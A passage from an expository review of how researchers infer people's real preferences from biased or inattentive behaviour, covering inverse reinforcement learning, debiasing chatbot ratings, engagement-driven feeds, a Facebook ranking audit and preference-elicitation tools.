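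Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. At the gym, the workout is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home. A naive person expects to follow the plan and joins, but then doesn't exercise. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. An observer who assumes rational choice could easily conclude that the sophisticated person doesn't care about fitness.

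Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built this distinction into a method that infers preferences, false beliefs and present bias together. They gave an action *a* in situation *s*, seen from a delay of *d* steps, the value

$$EU_d(s,a) = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + E\big[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

where *k* sets the strength of discounting and *a′* is the action the person expects to take next. The person chooses by the logit formula with *d* = 0. Naive people predict *a′* as if they will still see things from a distance, at delay *d* + 1. Sophisticated people predict it at delay 0, as they will really see it when the time comes.

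The examples are set in a small town drawn as a grid. In one, someone taking the shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes in. An identical branch of the shop was closer to the starting point, so a plain preference for doughnuts doesn't explain the route. In another example, someone reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

Evans and colleagues gave equal prior probability to all values, within limits, of the person's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise. A computer then applied Bayes' rule to every combination on a grid. If the person who ended up in the doughnut shop knew the town, they either chose very noisily or were naive. A naive person must have preferred the café, since they set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. The detour suggests a sophisticated person avoiding temptation, but it also fits someone who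 headed for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed and settled for the café.

The researchers then asked people to explain the same routes. The 120 participants who knew that the person had accurate beliefs and had earlier seemed to prefer the café rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible of four explanations. Another 71 participants, who had neither piece of information, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation, because temptation explains the routes only if the person's preferences fall within a narrow range.

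In the last experiment, 50 participants saw someone choose doughnuts twice and take the detour to the café once. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café, and 27 participants (54 per cent) agreed. That is too close to an even split to show that most people would make this inference. But if people inferred preferences by counting choices, nearly all the participants would have said the person preferred doughnuts.

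These comparisons show that the method interprets behaviour much as people do. They can't show that the method recovers true preferences, because the person in the town was imaginary. Evans and colleagues called for a standard other than human judgement.

Simulations can test these methods because the researcher knows what went into them. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an animal that looks for food in two boxes. The animal acts rationally on mistaken beliefs, expecting food to appear in one box in 20 per cent of time steps when the true figure is 15. From the animal's actions and the coloured cues it saw, their method recovered its beliefs about the boxes and the penalties it assigned to travelling and opening them. However, the method had a large advantage, because it was given the correct structure of the task and of the animal's reasoning and had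 to find only the numbers.

### Limited attention

A driver who skids on ice may not have noticed it. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who plan well but from a simplified picture of the road. The probability that a driver forms a picture *C* is

$$P(C) \propto \exp\Big(V(\pi_C) - |C| + \sum_i \lambda_i\, n_i(C)\Big)$$

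The first term is how well the driver would actually do by following the best plan for that picture. The second is a cost of 1 for each object in the picture. In the third, $n_i(C)$ is the number of objects of type *i*, such as ice patches, and $\lambda_i$ is the driver's bias towards noticing them.

Suppose noticing a patch of ice would improve the outcome by 20 points. The model subtracts 1 for including the patch, so a driver with a bias of −10 still gains 9 and will almost always notice it. If the patch matters by only 5 points, the same driver will almost always miss it. A driver with a bias of −100 will miss it in both cases.

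Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases on a simple grid and tried to infer each driver's biases from 125 trips. They recovered the biases well for ice and traffic cones but less well for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried a 100-point penalty and ended the trip, so in many situations even drivers with a strong bias noticed the car. When drivers with different biases all notice the car, the size of their biases can't be inferred from their behaviour.

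The researchers also tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could account for inattention as an unusual preference. They simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice, gave the standard method the true rewards, and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the discount factor and the amount of noise. The best fit was still poor. The original driver used two icy gaps between cones about equally often, while the fitted one mostly used the first and sometimes failed to reach the destination.

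The method recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each, using ten real road scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company. No human drivers took part, and the method assumed that the rewards were known. This is a strong assumption, because inattention and indifference can produce the same behavior, as in the example of the coffee-carrying robot.

### People who are still learning what they like

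Someone new to a film service may watch a few romances before finding out that they prefer thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer during this period, which depends on how the person learns.

One model of human error is a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can do almost as well as this person by predicting that their latest choice is their favourite. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values the other options. For example, a viewer who rates thrillers at 10 may end up watching only thrillers whether they rate comedies at 9 or at 2.

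The result is better for a learner who follows the logit formula and whose estimates of the rewards approach the truth. This learner still watches comedies now and then, at a rate that depends on how much worse the comedies are. The observer can work out the rewards from the average choice frequencies, where early mistakes matter less and less over time. The observer must know the noise level and must also fix the sum of the rewards, because the formula depends only on the differences between them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have proved this guarantee for the size of the error in the rewards, but some related guarantees for the logit learner are still conjectures.

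### Deciding which errors to look for

Each of these models allows for one or two kinds of error. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) puts such models into a common framework. A forward planner turns parameters into behaviour, and an inverse planner finds the parameters that best explain observed behaviour. The parameters can describe what the person values, how they choose actions, what they believe about the environment and how they update those beliefs. The analyst fixes some of these parameters as a standard of good decision-making and estimates the rest.

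Jarrett and colleagues propose a much broader version of inverse reinforcement learning for people with limited mental resources. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the special case in which the analyst estimates only the reward and assumes that the person's beliefs are accurate. In the broader version, the person maximises utility minus three penalties, for departing from their default actions, their default picture of the environment and their default way of updating beliefs. An analyst could use the estimated penalties to describe a doctor as inflexible, for example, or as slow to respond to surprising test results.

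Running the inverse planner and then the forward planner replaces the person's actual behaviour with the closest behaviour that the chosen parameters can produce. Jarrett and colleagues call this a projection. It always gives an answer, even when none of the parameters represents the person's real error. If an analyst models a tired radiologist with a parameter for caution but none for fatigue, the analyst may mistake the effects of fatigue for caution.

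Learning the errors from data would avoid having to list them in advance. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried this by learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, but according to Skalse and Abate they met significant practical difficulties. To learn a planner first, the analyst must either have some tasks where the person's preferences are already known or assume that the person is roughly rational. The analyst must also assume that people make the same errors in the new task, which may not hold. Judging by the estimates of present bias, a factor learned from choices about money would be too close to 1 for choices about food.

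### What a wrong model costs

Every model of human choice is wrong in some respect, so it matters which mistakes are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) identified the harmless ones for the three standard models, assuming unlimited data. They take a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if the assumed model were true, and ask whether it has the same best policy as the true reward and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

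| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policy correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None; the ranking is unrecoverable even if the model is right |
| Noisy-rational choice with perfect planning | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often | A wrong noise level only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong noise level only |

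Noisy-rational choice is therefore much safer to assume than perfect choice, because it allows for occasional mistakes. It still fails when a bias makes the mistake more common than the right choice. In the snack example, if the present-bias factor were 0.8 instead of 0.7, the person would eat the snack only 40 per cent of the time. An analyst who ignored present bias would correctly infer that refusing is better, but would estimate the harm from eating it at 6.4 instead of 8. At 0.7, the person eats the snack 60 per cent of the time, so the analyst would wrongly infer that eating it is better.

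Skalse and Abate also proved that almost any model fails if the analyst assumes the wrong discount factor. This happens because of reward shaping, described in the last section, which adds a bonus for entering a state and a deduction one step later. Suppose the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus is 90 and the deduction is 100. When the person enters the state, the deduction is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the two cancel and the analyst can't tell whether they belong in the reward. But if the person's discount factor is really 0.8, the deduction is worth only 80, and entering the state earns an extra 10 points, which may be enough to change the best policy.

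A wrong belief about what actions lead to causes a similar failure. Suppose the analyst thinks an action has two equally likely outcomes. Adding 10 to the reward for the first and subtracting 10 from the reward for the second would then leave the action's average reward unchanged, so the analyst can't rule out the altered rewards. If the real chances are 60 per cent for the first outcome and 40 per cent for the second, the change makes the action worth 2 points more.

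These theorems require the best policy to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct results, but the 2023 paper doesn't prove this. The shaping example suggests that whether this holds depends on how large the bonus and deduction can be. With a true factor of 0.89, the example leaves only 1 extra point, but making both a hundred times larger would leave 100. An anchor action, whose reward the analyst knows in every state, would prevent this by ruling out shaping.

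The discount factor is also hard to check from choices alone, as Rust's bus study showed. Accurate predictions are weak evidence that a model is right. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could do worse if it contains even minor errors.

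Even an analyst who knows a person's present bias exactly may not be able to infer what the person would choose without it. Suppose the analyst knows that the snack eater's factor is 0.7 but doesn't know how much pleasure the snack gives. Eating it 60 per cent of the time fits a pleasure of 6 and a later cost of 8, which makes the snack harmful. It also fits a pleasure of 1.1 and a later cost of 1, since 1.1 − 0.7 and 6 − 5.6 are both 0.4, but then the snack is good for the person. The 2025 paper by Skalse and Abate proves that this kind of ambiguity is nearly universal in tasks with a limited number of steps. Behaviour produced under one form of discounting generally doesn't identify what the same person should do under another. The analyst therefore needs further information, such as how much the person enjoys the snack.

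### When errors reveal more than good decisions

If the analyst has the right model of a person's errors, those errors can be useful evidence. Someone who always picks the better of two options shows which one is better, but not by how much. If the person sometimes picks the worse one, the analyst can use the logit formula to estimate the size of the difference from how often that happens.

Consistent biases can also help. Suppose an analyst knows that the snack's pleasure is worth 6, and ignore noise. If the later cost is 8, a rational person refuses the snack both in advance and on the day, so the analyst learns only that the cost is above 6. A person with a known factor of 0.7 refuses it in advance but eats it on the day. From the refusal, the analyst again learns that the cost is above 6, and from the eating, that it is below 6/0.7, or about 8.57.

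Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this idea in experiments with many models from behavioural psychology. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that correctly modelled irrational behaviour can reveal more about rewards than perfectly rational behaviour. Skalse and Abate report that the same experiments produced large errors when the model of behaviour was wrong, and smaller ones as the model improved. The benefit therefore depends on having a good model of the bias, and nobody has one for most biases.

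### Discounting biased ratings of AI answers

Companies that train chatbots on people's ratings usually assume that every rating is equally reliable. Horter and colleagues instead adjust the assumed rationality for each rating. They multiply the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number between 0 and 1, which is lower the more likely the rating seems to reflect a known bias. A language model judges this likelihood from the question, the two answers and the rater's choice.

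One example is a well-known puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rating that favours the impossible answer would get a low number, while one that favours the correct answer would keep a high number.

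Suppose three raters prefer the biased answer and one prefers the correct answer. If all four count equally, the best-fitting reward for the biased answer is higher by ln 3, or 1.10. If the three biased ratings get a rationality of 0.1 and the other gets 1, the reward for the correct answer is higher by about 1.64. A minority of good ratings can therefore outweigh a biased majority, as long as the judge can tell which ratings are biased.

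Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, using simulated ratings in which three out of four favoured the biased answer. The starting language model answered correctly 42.4 per cent of the time. Training with a fixed rationality reduced this to about 1.8 per cent, while training with adjusted rationality raised it to 67.6 per cent. On a smaller set of questions, with only 21 test questions, the improvement over the starting model was not statistically significant.

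The method depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with training at a fixed rationality. The gain was at most 1 point for the four biases that it identified little better than chance. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its verdicts there. They used questions with known answers to choose other settings, so the fixed-rationality method had less information.

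Lowering the rationality of a rating treats a bias as noise. The method gives less weight to a biased rating, whereas the present-bias model uses a biased choice to work out what the person wants. If every rater made the same mistake, there would be no good ratings to weight more heavily. Horter and colleagues recognise a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer. They defend doing so because they limit it to biases that long-running psychological experiments have established. That defence is strongest for questions like the one about Linda, where logic determines the right answer.

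## Finding what users want behind what they click

Unlike people asked which of two chatbot answers they prefer, people scrolling through a feed are rarely giving an opinion. The platform still records what they click and how long they watch, and usually uses these records to decide what to show them next.

### Why a longer session can be worth less

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen, while system 2 is deliberate and thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's own, which is a normative assumption. After each item, system 1 responds first. With probability *p*, the item appeals to system 1 and the user continues to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app.

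While system 2 is interested, each item is worth *v* to it on average. After each item its interest continues with probability *q*, and once its interest ends, further items are worth nothing. For every item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever they could have been doing instead.

The user therefore wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that, system 1 may keep the session going, with probability *p* of one more item, *p*² of a second, and so on, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*). The averages for a whole session are

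$$\text{items} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Each unwanted item makes the session longer and lowers its value by *W*. The platform sees the number of items but not the value.

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5, *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0. The user watches 10 items and gains 5. The platform then changes its content, and the average session grows to 14 items. At least three different changes could have caused this.

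| Change in the content | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 |
| It stays interesting for longer (*q* = 0.929) | 14 | 7 |
| It takes longer to deliver less (*q* = 0.929, *v* = 1.2) | 14 | 2.8 |
| It is harder to stop watching (*p* = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content, it must either be harder to stop watching or hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item. An example of the second kind is a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

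If the platform keeps making its content harder to stop watching, sessions reach 15 items when *p* is five sixths, and their value falls to zero. If *p* rises any further, a visit is worse than staying away, so system 2 stops opening the app and engagement drops to zero. A platform that tracked only session length would see steady improvement until its heaviest users suddenly quit.

Content that is hard to stop watching can still be good for users if it is also better. Suppose *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. The value of a session then rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. A platform that removed everything compelling would leave these users worse off.

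To find out which kind of content it has, a platform could ask users how satisfied they were after each session. But comparing long sessions with short ones might wrongly suggest that the change helped users, when it had cut the average value of a session from 5 to 1. In the version that is harder to stop watching, a ten-item session is worth about −0.3 on average and a 30-item session about 4.4, because very long sessions tend to be ones in which the user stayed interested. Comparing satisfaction before and after the change would avoid this mistake.

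The platform could also ask how much people had wanted to watch. If they wanted 10 items and watched 14, the four extra items imply that *p* is 0.8. This measures unwanted viewing, but reducing it to zero would be a poor goal, since someone who never opens the app has none.

### How far ahead users must plan to steer a feed

Users who know that an algorithm learns from their behaviour can try to change what it recommends by ignoring tempting content. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates when this is worth the effort. In the model, the user's deliberate system 2 decides whether to accept each recommendation, and the impulsive system 1 determines how long the user then stays.

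In one of Shirali's examples, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose a calm recommendation is worth 10 to this listener and one of the singer's songs is worth 8, but the singer keeps them listening twice as long. An algorithm that maximises listening time will recommend the singer's songs, unless it learns that this listener will refuse them.

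Refusing costs the listener 8 now. In return, the algorithm works out what kind of listener this is and recommends calm music from then on. With a discount factor of *β*, refusing is better if

$$\frac{10\beta}{1-\beta} > \frac{8}{1-\beta}$$

so *β* must be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon of 1/(1 − *β*), which here has to be longer than five recommendations. If the singer's songs were worth 9.5, the horizon would have to be longer than 20. Listeners who don't plan that far ahead accept the singer every time, and the algorithm never learns that they would prefer something else. The calculation applies to people with uncommon tastes, because the algorithm starts by recommending what suits everyone else.

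A button for signalling disinterest shortens the horizon, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If pressing it subtracts 1 from the listener's payoff, the listener in the example needs to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead. Because they can use the button to signal what they want, they can still accept the singer almost half the time instead of giving up those songs. This assumes that the algorithm treats a press as a sign of disinterest and responds to it, and that users know what each kind of content is worth to them.

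### The Facebook audit

Impulse can affect whom people pay attention to as well as how long they scroll. Psychologists have found that people tend to favour their own group more when they act quickly. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether algorithms that learn from quick behaviour acquire this bias.

One study compared Facebook's News Feed algorithm, which ranks posts from a user's friends, with its People You May Know algorithm, which suggests new friends. In a survey, 300 Facebook users reported thinking more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index.

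For the main US study, 662 people shared their screens with research staff, who recorded the first 60 posts in each person's News Feed and each poster's apparent race. Participants rated how much they wanted to see each post on a scale from 1 to 7. The staff also recorded the first 60 friend suggestions for 436 of the participants. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about race, and none of the 50 people they asked at the end had guessed.

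Participants were about equally keen to see posts by friends of their own race and of other races. But when two posts had the same rating, News Feed ranked the own-race post 1.19 places higher on average. This lifted own-race posts in the lowest quarter of ratings above other-race posts in the next quarter, so the ranking must have depended only weakly on what people said they wanted. The researchers found no own-race advantage in the friend suggestions and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places.

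They repeated the study with 200 people in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. News Feed placed posts by friends of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. The difference in friend suggestions was about 0.2 places, but with this smaller sample the researchers could not rule out an advantage of up to 0.84 places.

For 104 of the US participants, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. Friends of the same race had written 44.7 per cent of the posts these people most wanted to see, 50.5 per cent of the first ten that News Feed showed them, and 59.9 per cent of those they had responded to. One would expect this pattern if the algorithm had learned from people's reactions instead of their stated wishes.

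### Whether haste explains the bias

The audit is good evidence that News Feed departs from what people say they want, but weaker evidence that automatic behaviour is the reason, because the two algorithms differ in many other ways. For example, people may react more to friends of their own race because those friendships are closer. The result held when Agan and colleagues looked only at posts by people outside the family, but closeness still varies among friends.

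Participants also rated posts by how much they wanted to see them, but friend suggestions by how familiar the person was. This difference matters for the worry that people hid a real preference for their own race out of politeness. The researchers reply that such politeness should have affected both sets of ratings, but people have little reason to be polite about whether they recognise someone.

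Agan and colleagues ran an experiment to isolate the effect of haste. They asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of recommendations, and randomly assigned each recommendation a name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and a much less stressful clock. The rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for the others.

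The result did not replicate in a second experiment with 753 white men. The own-group advantage was 0.5 points for those in a hurry and 0.8 for the rest, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The researchers then trained a ranking algorithm on each set of choices. In the first experiment, the algorithm trained on rushed choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, compared with about 1 place for the one trained on unhurried choices. In the second, the figures were 3.3 and 1.9, even though the choices themselves showed no sign that rushing people made them more biased. Agan and colleagues argue that an algorithm can reveal a bias too small to detect in the choices, because it averages out much of the noise and turns small differences in click rates into differences in rank. But ranking also magnifies differences that arose by chance in the training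 data.

A trial registration with the same title, *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), describes a larger version with 3,200 white men. Some of them would have only one minute, because the researchers don't know how much pressure it takes to make people choose automatically. According to the registration, the study can detect a difference as small as 2.1 percentage points between rushed and unhurried participants. The difference in the first experiment was 1.7 points, so even the larger study could miss an effect of that size.

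### Correcting clicks for position

Platforms can correct some distortions without knowing much about their users' minds. The best understood distortion is position bias, the habit of clicking on whatever is near the top. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a feed that recommends academic papers on the social network Bluesky, found strong position effects in about 162,000 likes and 41,000 reposts. But if a feed already puts better posts higher, part of any drop in likes and reposts further down reflects quality. Platforms can separate the effect of position from that of quality.

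1. Show the same items to different users in a random order.
2. Compare how often people click on the same item in different positions. This gives the relative chance that they look at each position.
3. Divide each item's click rate by the chance that people looked at it.

Suppose people look at the top item in 80 per cent of sessions and the tenth in 20 per cent. If they click on the top item in 8 per cent of sessions and the tenth in 4 per cent, the click rates when people look are 10 and 20 per cent, so the tenth item should move up.

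Without this correction, a biased ranking can produce more biased data. In a third film experiment, Agan and colleagues gave some people a list ranked by the algorithm trained on rushed choices and gave others a list in random order. People with the ranked list chose more films recommended by their own group, although the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

Correcting for position estimates what people would click on if they looked at everything. They might still click on things they would rather avoid.

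### Using return visits

Opening an app can be a more deliberate decision than watching one more video. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms look at how many people use them as well as how long each session lasts.

Suppose, in the model, that the value of the user's alternatives, *W*, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2 each day. System 2 opens the app when *W* is below the average value of an item, counting unwanted items as worth nothing. With the original content, this happens on 75 per cent of days. The figure stays the same if the content remains interesting for longer, but drops to 60 per cent if the content takes longer to deliver less value, and to 54 per cent if it is harder to stop watching. Longer sessions are therefore a good sign if visits hold steady, but a warning if visits fall.

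This works only if people decide to visit for good reasons. Someone who opens an app out of habit whenever they pick up their phone may return often to something they regret using. The model also leaves out addiction, which changes people so that staying away becomes unpleasant. In that case, frequent visits could be a sign of harm.

### Comparing quick and careful signals

Platforms can also compare clicks with more deliberate signals, such as comments. Agan and colleagues surveyed 576 adults and found large differences in how carefully people say they consider various actions on websites and apps. A platform could use a similar survey to rate how deliberate its own signals are, then look for content where quick and careful signals disagree.

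Even the careful signals contain some bias, so the platform has to extrapolate to how people would act with full deliberation. Suppose that, on a scale of automatic behaviour from 0 to 10, liking a post scores 8 and commenting on it scores 4. Suppose also that people are 12 percentage points more likely to like a post from their own group, and 6 points more likely to comment on it. The platform would use these two differences to estimate the difference at a score of 0, which represents full deliberation.

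A straight line through the two observations gives zero, which would mean that the whole bias is due to haste. But the bias might halve with every four-point drop in the score. That curve also fits both observations exactly, and it leaves a difference of 3 points that people would endorse on reflection. More likes and comments would make the figures of 12 and 6 more precise but wouldn't show which curve is right. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue that a platform needs a mathematical model of automatic behaviour here, because it has to rely on psychological theory to determine whether the bias levels off or keeps falling outside the range of the data.

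It also has to say whether the signals measure the same thing. A long, carefully written comment may be a complaint.

### Surveying a few users and correcting the rest

A survey can replace some of this extrapolation with direct evidence. Agan and colleagues propose a procedure that needs answers from only a small share of users.

1. Ask a sample of users how much they want to see particular items, and record what they click on.
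2. Put the answers and the clicks on the same scale, and subtract one from the other.
3. Train a model to predict this gap from the characteristics of the user and the item.
4. Add the predicted gap to the click prediction for every user, including those who never took the survey.

Suppose people in the survey click on 30 per cent of angry political clips but want to see only 10 per cent of them. For cookery clips, the figures are 20 and 25 per cent. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives corrections of −20 and +5 percentage points. If the platform predicts click rates of 28 per cent for a new angry political clip and 18 per cent for a new cookery clip, their corrected scores are 8 and 23, so the cookery clip now ranks above the political one.

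The platform doesn't have to decide in advance which groups or topics might suffer from bias, because the model can find the gaps between what users click and what they want. But it will miss any gap that depends on something it has no data about, and its corrections will be wrong for users who differ from the people surveyed in ways the data don't capture. Some platforms already do something similar. According to *Bonsai* (2025), which describes a system for building feeds from users' stated intentions, they ask users whether a post was worth their time and train models to predict the answers for other posts.

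The procedure assumes that temptation doesn't affect survey answers. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that ratings are more deliberate than choices. In its model, every item has enrichment (its real value to the user) and temptation (its immediate appeal). Both affect choices and ratings, but enrichment has more weight in ratings than in choices.

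Suppose a film scores 7 in choices and 6 in ratings, and choices give a weight of 40 per cent to enrichment and 60 per cent to temptation. If ratings depend only on enrichment, the film's enrichment is 6. If ratings instead give 60 per cent to enrichment and 40 per cent to temptation, its enrichment is 4 and its temptation is 9. We can't tell from the two scores alone which weighting of the ratings is right.

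Anwar and colleagues also point out that people may not watch what is best for them even when a platform finds it. One of them rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, a nearly four-hour film, and returned the DVD unwatched four months later, but finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight.

In the model, a documentary with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 2 has a choice score of 4.8. If the alternative is scrolling through another app, with an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 7, the user chooses the app because it scores 5, and gains only 2 in enrichment. A comedy rated 6 on both measures has a choice score of 6, so the user would choose it over the app and gain more than if the documentary were recommended. On a plane with no other entertainment, the documentary would be the better recommendation. In simulations and on a set of real film ratings, this approach did better than recommending by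 choices alone or by enrichment alone.

### Finding tastes that clicks have never revealed

None of these corrections will reveal a taste for something the platform has never shown. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that recommends two items at a time. Most users prefer popular content, while a few greatly prefer something niche. If those users are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by never showing anything niche, so it never finds out who they are.

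Besbes and colleagues propose instead that the platform start by showing users one popular and one niche item, then stop showing niche items to those whose choices suggest they don't like them. For a fairly patient platform, this raises total value to users by 53.4 per cent and lowers engagement by only 0.12 per cent.

The size of the gain depends heavily on how much the model assumes the few users care. If 1 per cent of users love niche content, the model sets that content's basic value to them at 99, compared with 1 for popular content. Engagement barely changes because it counts each choice equally, however much the user enjoys it. The model supports occasional experiments with unfamiliar content, but it can't show how much a real platform's users would gain.

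### Feeds built from what people say they want

Several studies have built such feeds and compared them with ordinary ones. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news posts in the order they wanted to see them. Their feeds resembled the order that would maximise engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. Despite some critics' fears about personal feeds, these did not shut out opposing political views, and participants said they wanted to see a range of views.

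*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) created feeds from interviews about what people wanted. Participants preferred the new feed to a baseline 48 per cent of the time, preferred the baseline 29 per cent of the time, and had no preference 23 per cent of the time. When people specified their preferences through a structured manual process, the result was close to even, at 33 per cent for the new feed and 28 per cent for the baseline. The way a platform asks people what they want therefore seems to affect whether they prefer the resulting feed.

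Anwar and colleagues report a similar result from a study of Twitter by Milli and colleagues. Political tweets selected by users' stated preferences satisfied users more and produced fewer negative emotions than those selected for engagement.

Platforms may be reluctant to make such changes because engagement can fall. According to *Bonsai*, when Meta tested feeds closer to chronological order in 2020, people spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram. These figures don't show whether users were better or worse off, since a shorter session may be worse or may leave out only what the user didn't want.

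Another experiment paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues) reports that these users felt better and used Facebook 22 per cent less after the experiment ended. If they had valued all of their earlier use, they would probably have gone back to it. But the experiment removed the whole platform, so it can't show how much a better ranking would help.

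### Reflection while scrolling

Because people's preferences change and people tend to forget about settings pages, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built *Compass*, a browser extension that prompts people for their preferences while they watch YouTube Shorts. A user might ask to see more science facts and avoid video games. When it is unclear whether a video matches one of these preferences, Compass prompts the user and uses the answer to refine its description of the preference. It also suggests new preferences based on what the user watches and dislikes.

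Compass then does much of the steering that Shirali's model leaves to the user. If fewer than 6 per cent of the videos over the past 48 hours match something the user wants more of, it searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend more. If this has too little effect, it inserts matching videos into the feed. It also removes videos the user wants to avoid.

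In a ten-day study, eight people used Compass and seven used a version without the prompts or the continuous steering. The second group could write the same kinds of preferences, but had to update them and restart the steering themselves.

| Measure | Compass | Self-managed version |
|---|---|---|
| Videos matching what users wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
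| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Compass inserted some of the matching videos itself, which partly explains their larger share of the feed. The watch time is more informative, because people could have skipped those videos but spent a disproportionate amount of time on them. One person with the self-managed version forgot it existed.

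Compass users also felt more in control of their feeds. They rated their time as better spent, but this difference was not statistically significant, and with 15 people the study could have missed a real improvement. The researchers asked everyone to watch in 30-minute sessions, so the study can't show whether Compass would lead people to spend less time on the app.

### When people misjudge their own reasons

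All these remedies rely at some point on what people say, and people can be wrong about their own preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI system help them write. The 16 emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the sender and whether the email was routine. Afterwards, participants ranked these four factors by how much each had mattered.

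Urgency ranked first but had almost no correlation with the choices, while effort had a correlation of 0.597 with them. When people explained individual choices at the time, 20.3 per cent of their explanations mentioned urgency. Looking back at the end, 66 per cent of participants mentioned it.

Lai and colleagues then tested how well different weights on the four factors predicted the choices. Weights based on participants' rankings were right 57.7 per cent of the time, equal weights 58.9 per cent, and weights based on their behaviour 61.3 per cent. The researchers conclude that designers should learn from behaviour instead of surveys.

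The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Participants considered urgency and effort almost equally important, giving them average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. The 3.6 percentage point gap in accuracy came from a test of predicting choices, which favours weights derived from choices. The choices were also about imaginary emails, with no real deadlines. Someone who picked the laborious email in the experiment might still want help with the urgent one on a busy afternoon.

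The study shows that people can be poor at explaining what drives their choices. Morewedge and colleagues make the same point about intuitive decisions in general. People know that they prefer nachos, for example, but often don't know how they arrived at that preference. Morewedge and colleagues conclude that platforms should use both surveys and behavioural data.

This is also a reason to ask people about particular items. The Facebook audit asked people whether they wanted to see a given post, which they could answer without knowing what usually influences them. Compass starts with people's general descriptions of what they want, which are prone to the mistake Lai and colleagues found, but users can correct these descriptions as they watch. They made 73 of their 92 preference changes in the feed itself, while looking at actual videos.

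## Recovering an expert's standard from the expert's decisions

When a radiologist sends a patient home, the patient may come back a few days later with pneumonia. Unlike clicks on a feed, experts' decisions often have outcomes like this. Researchers can use these outcomes to work out how well an expert reads the evidence and how the expert weighs one kind of mistake against another.

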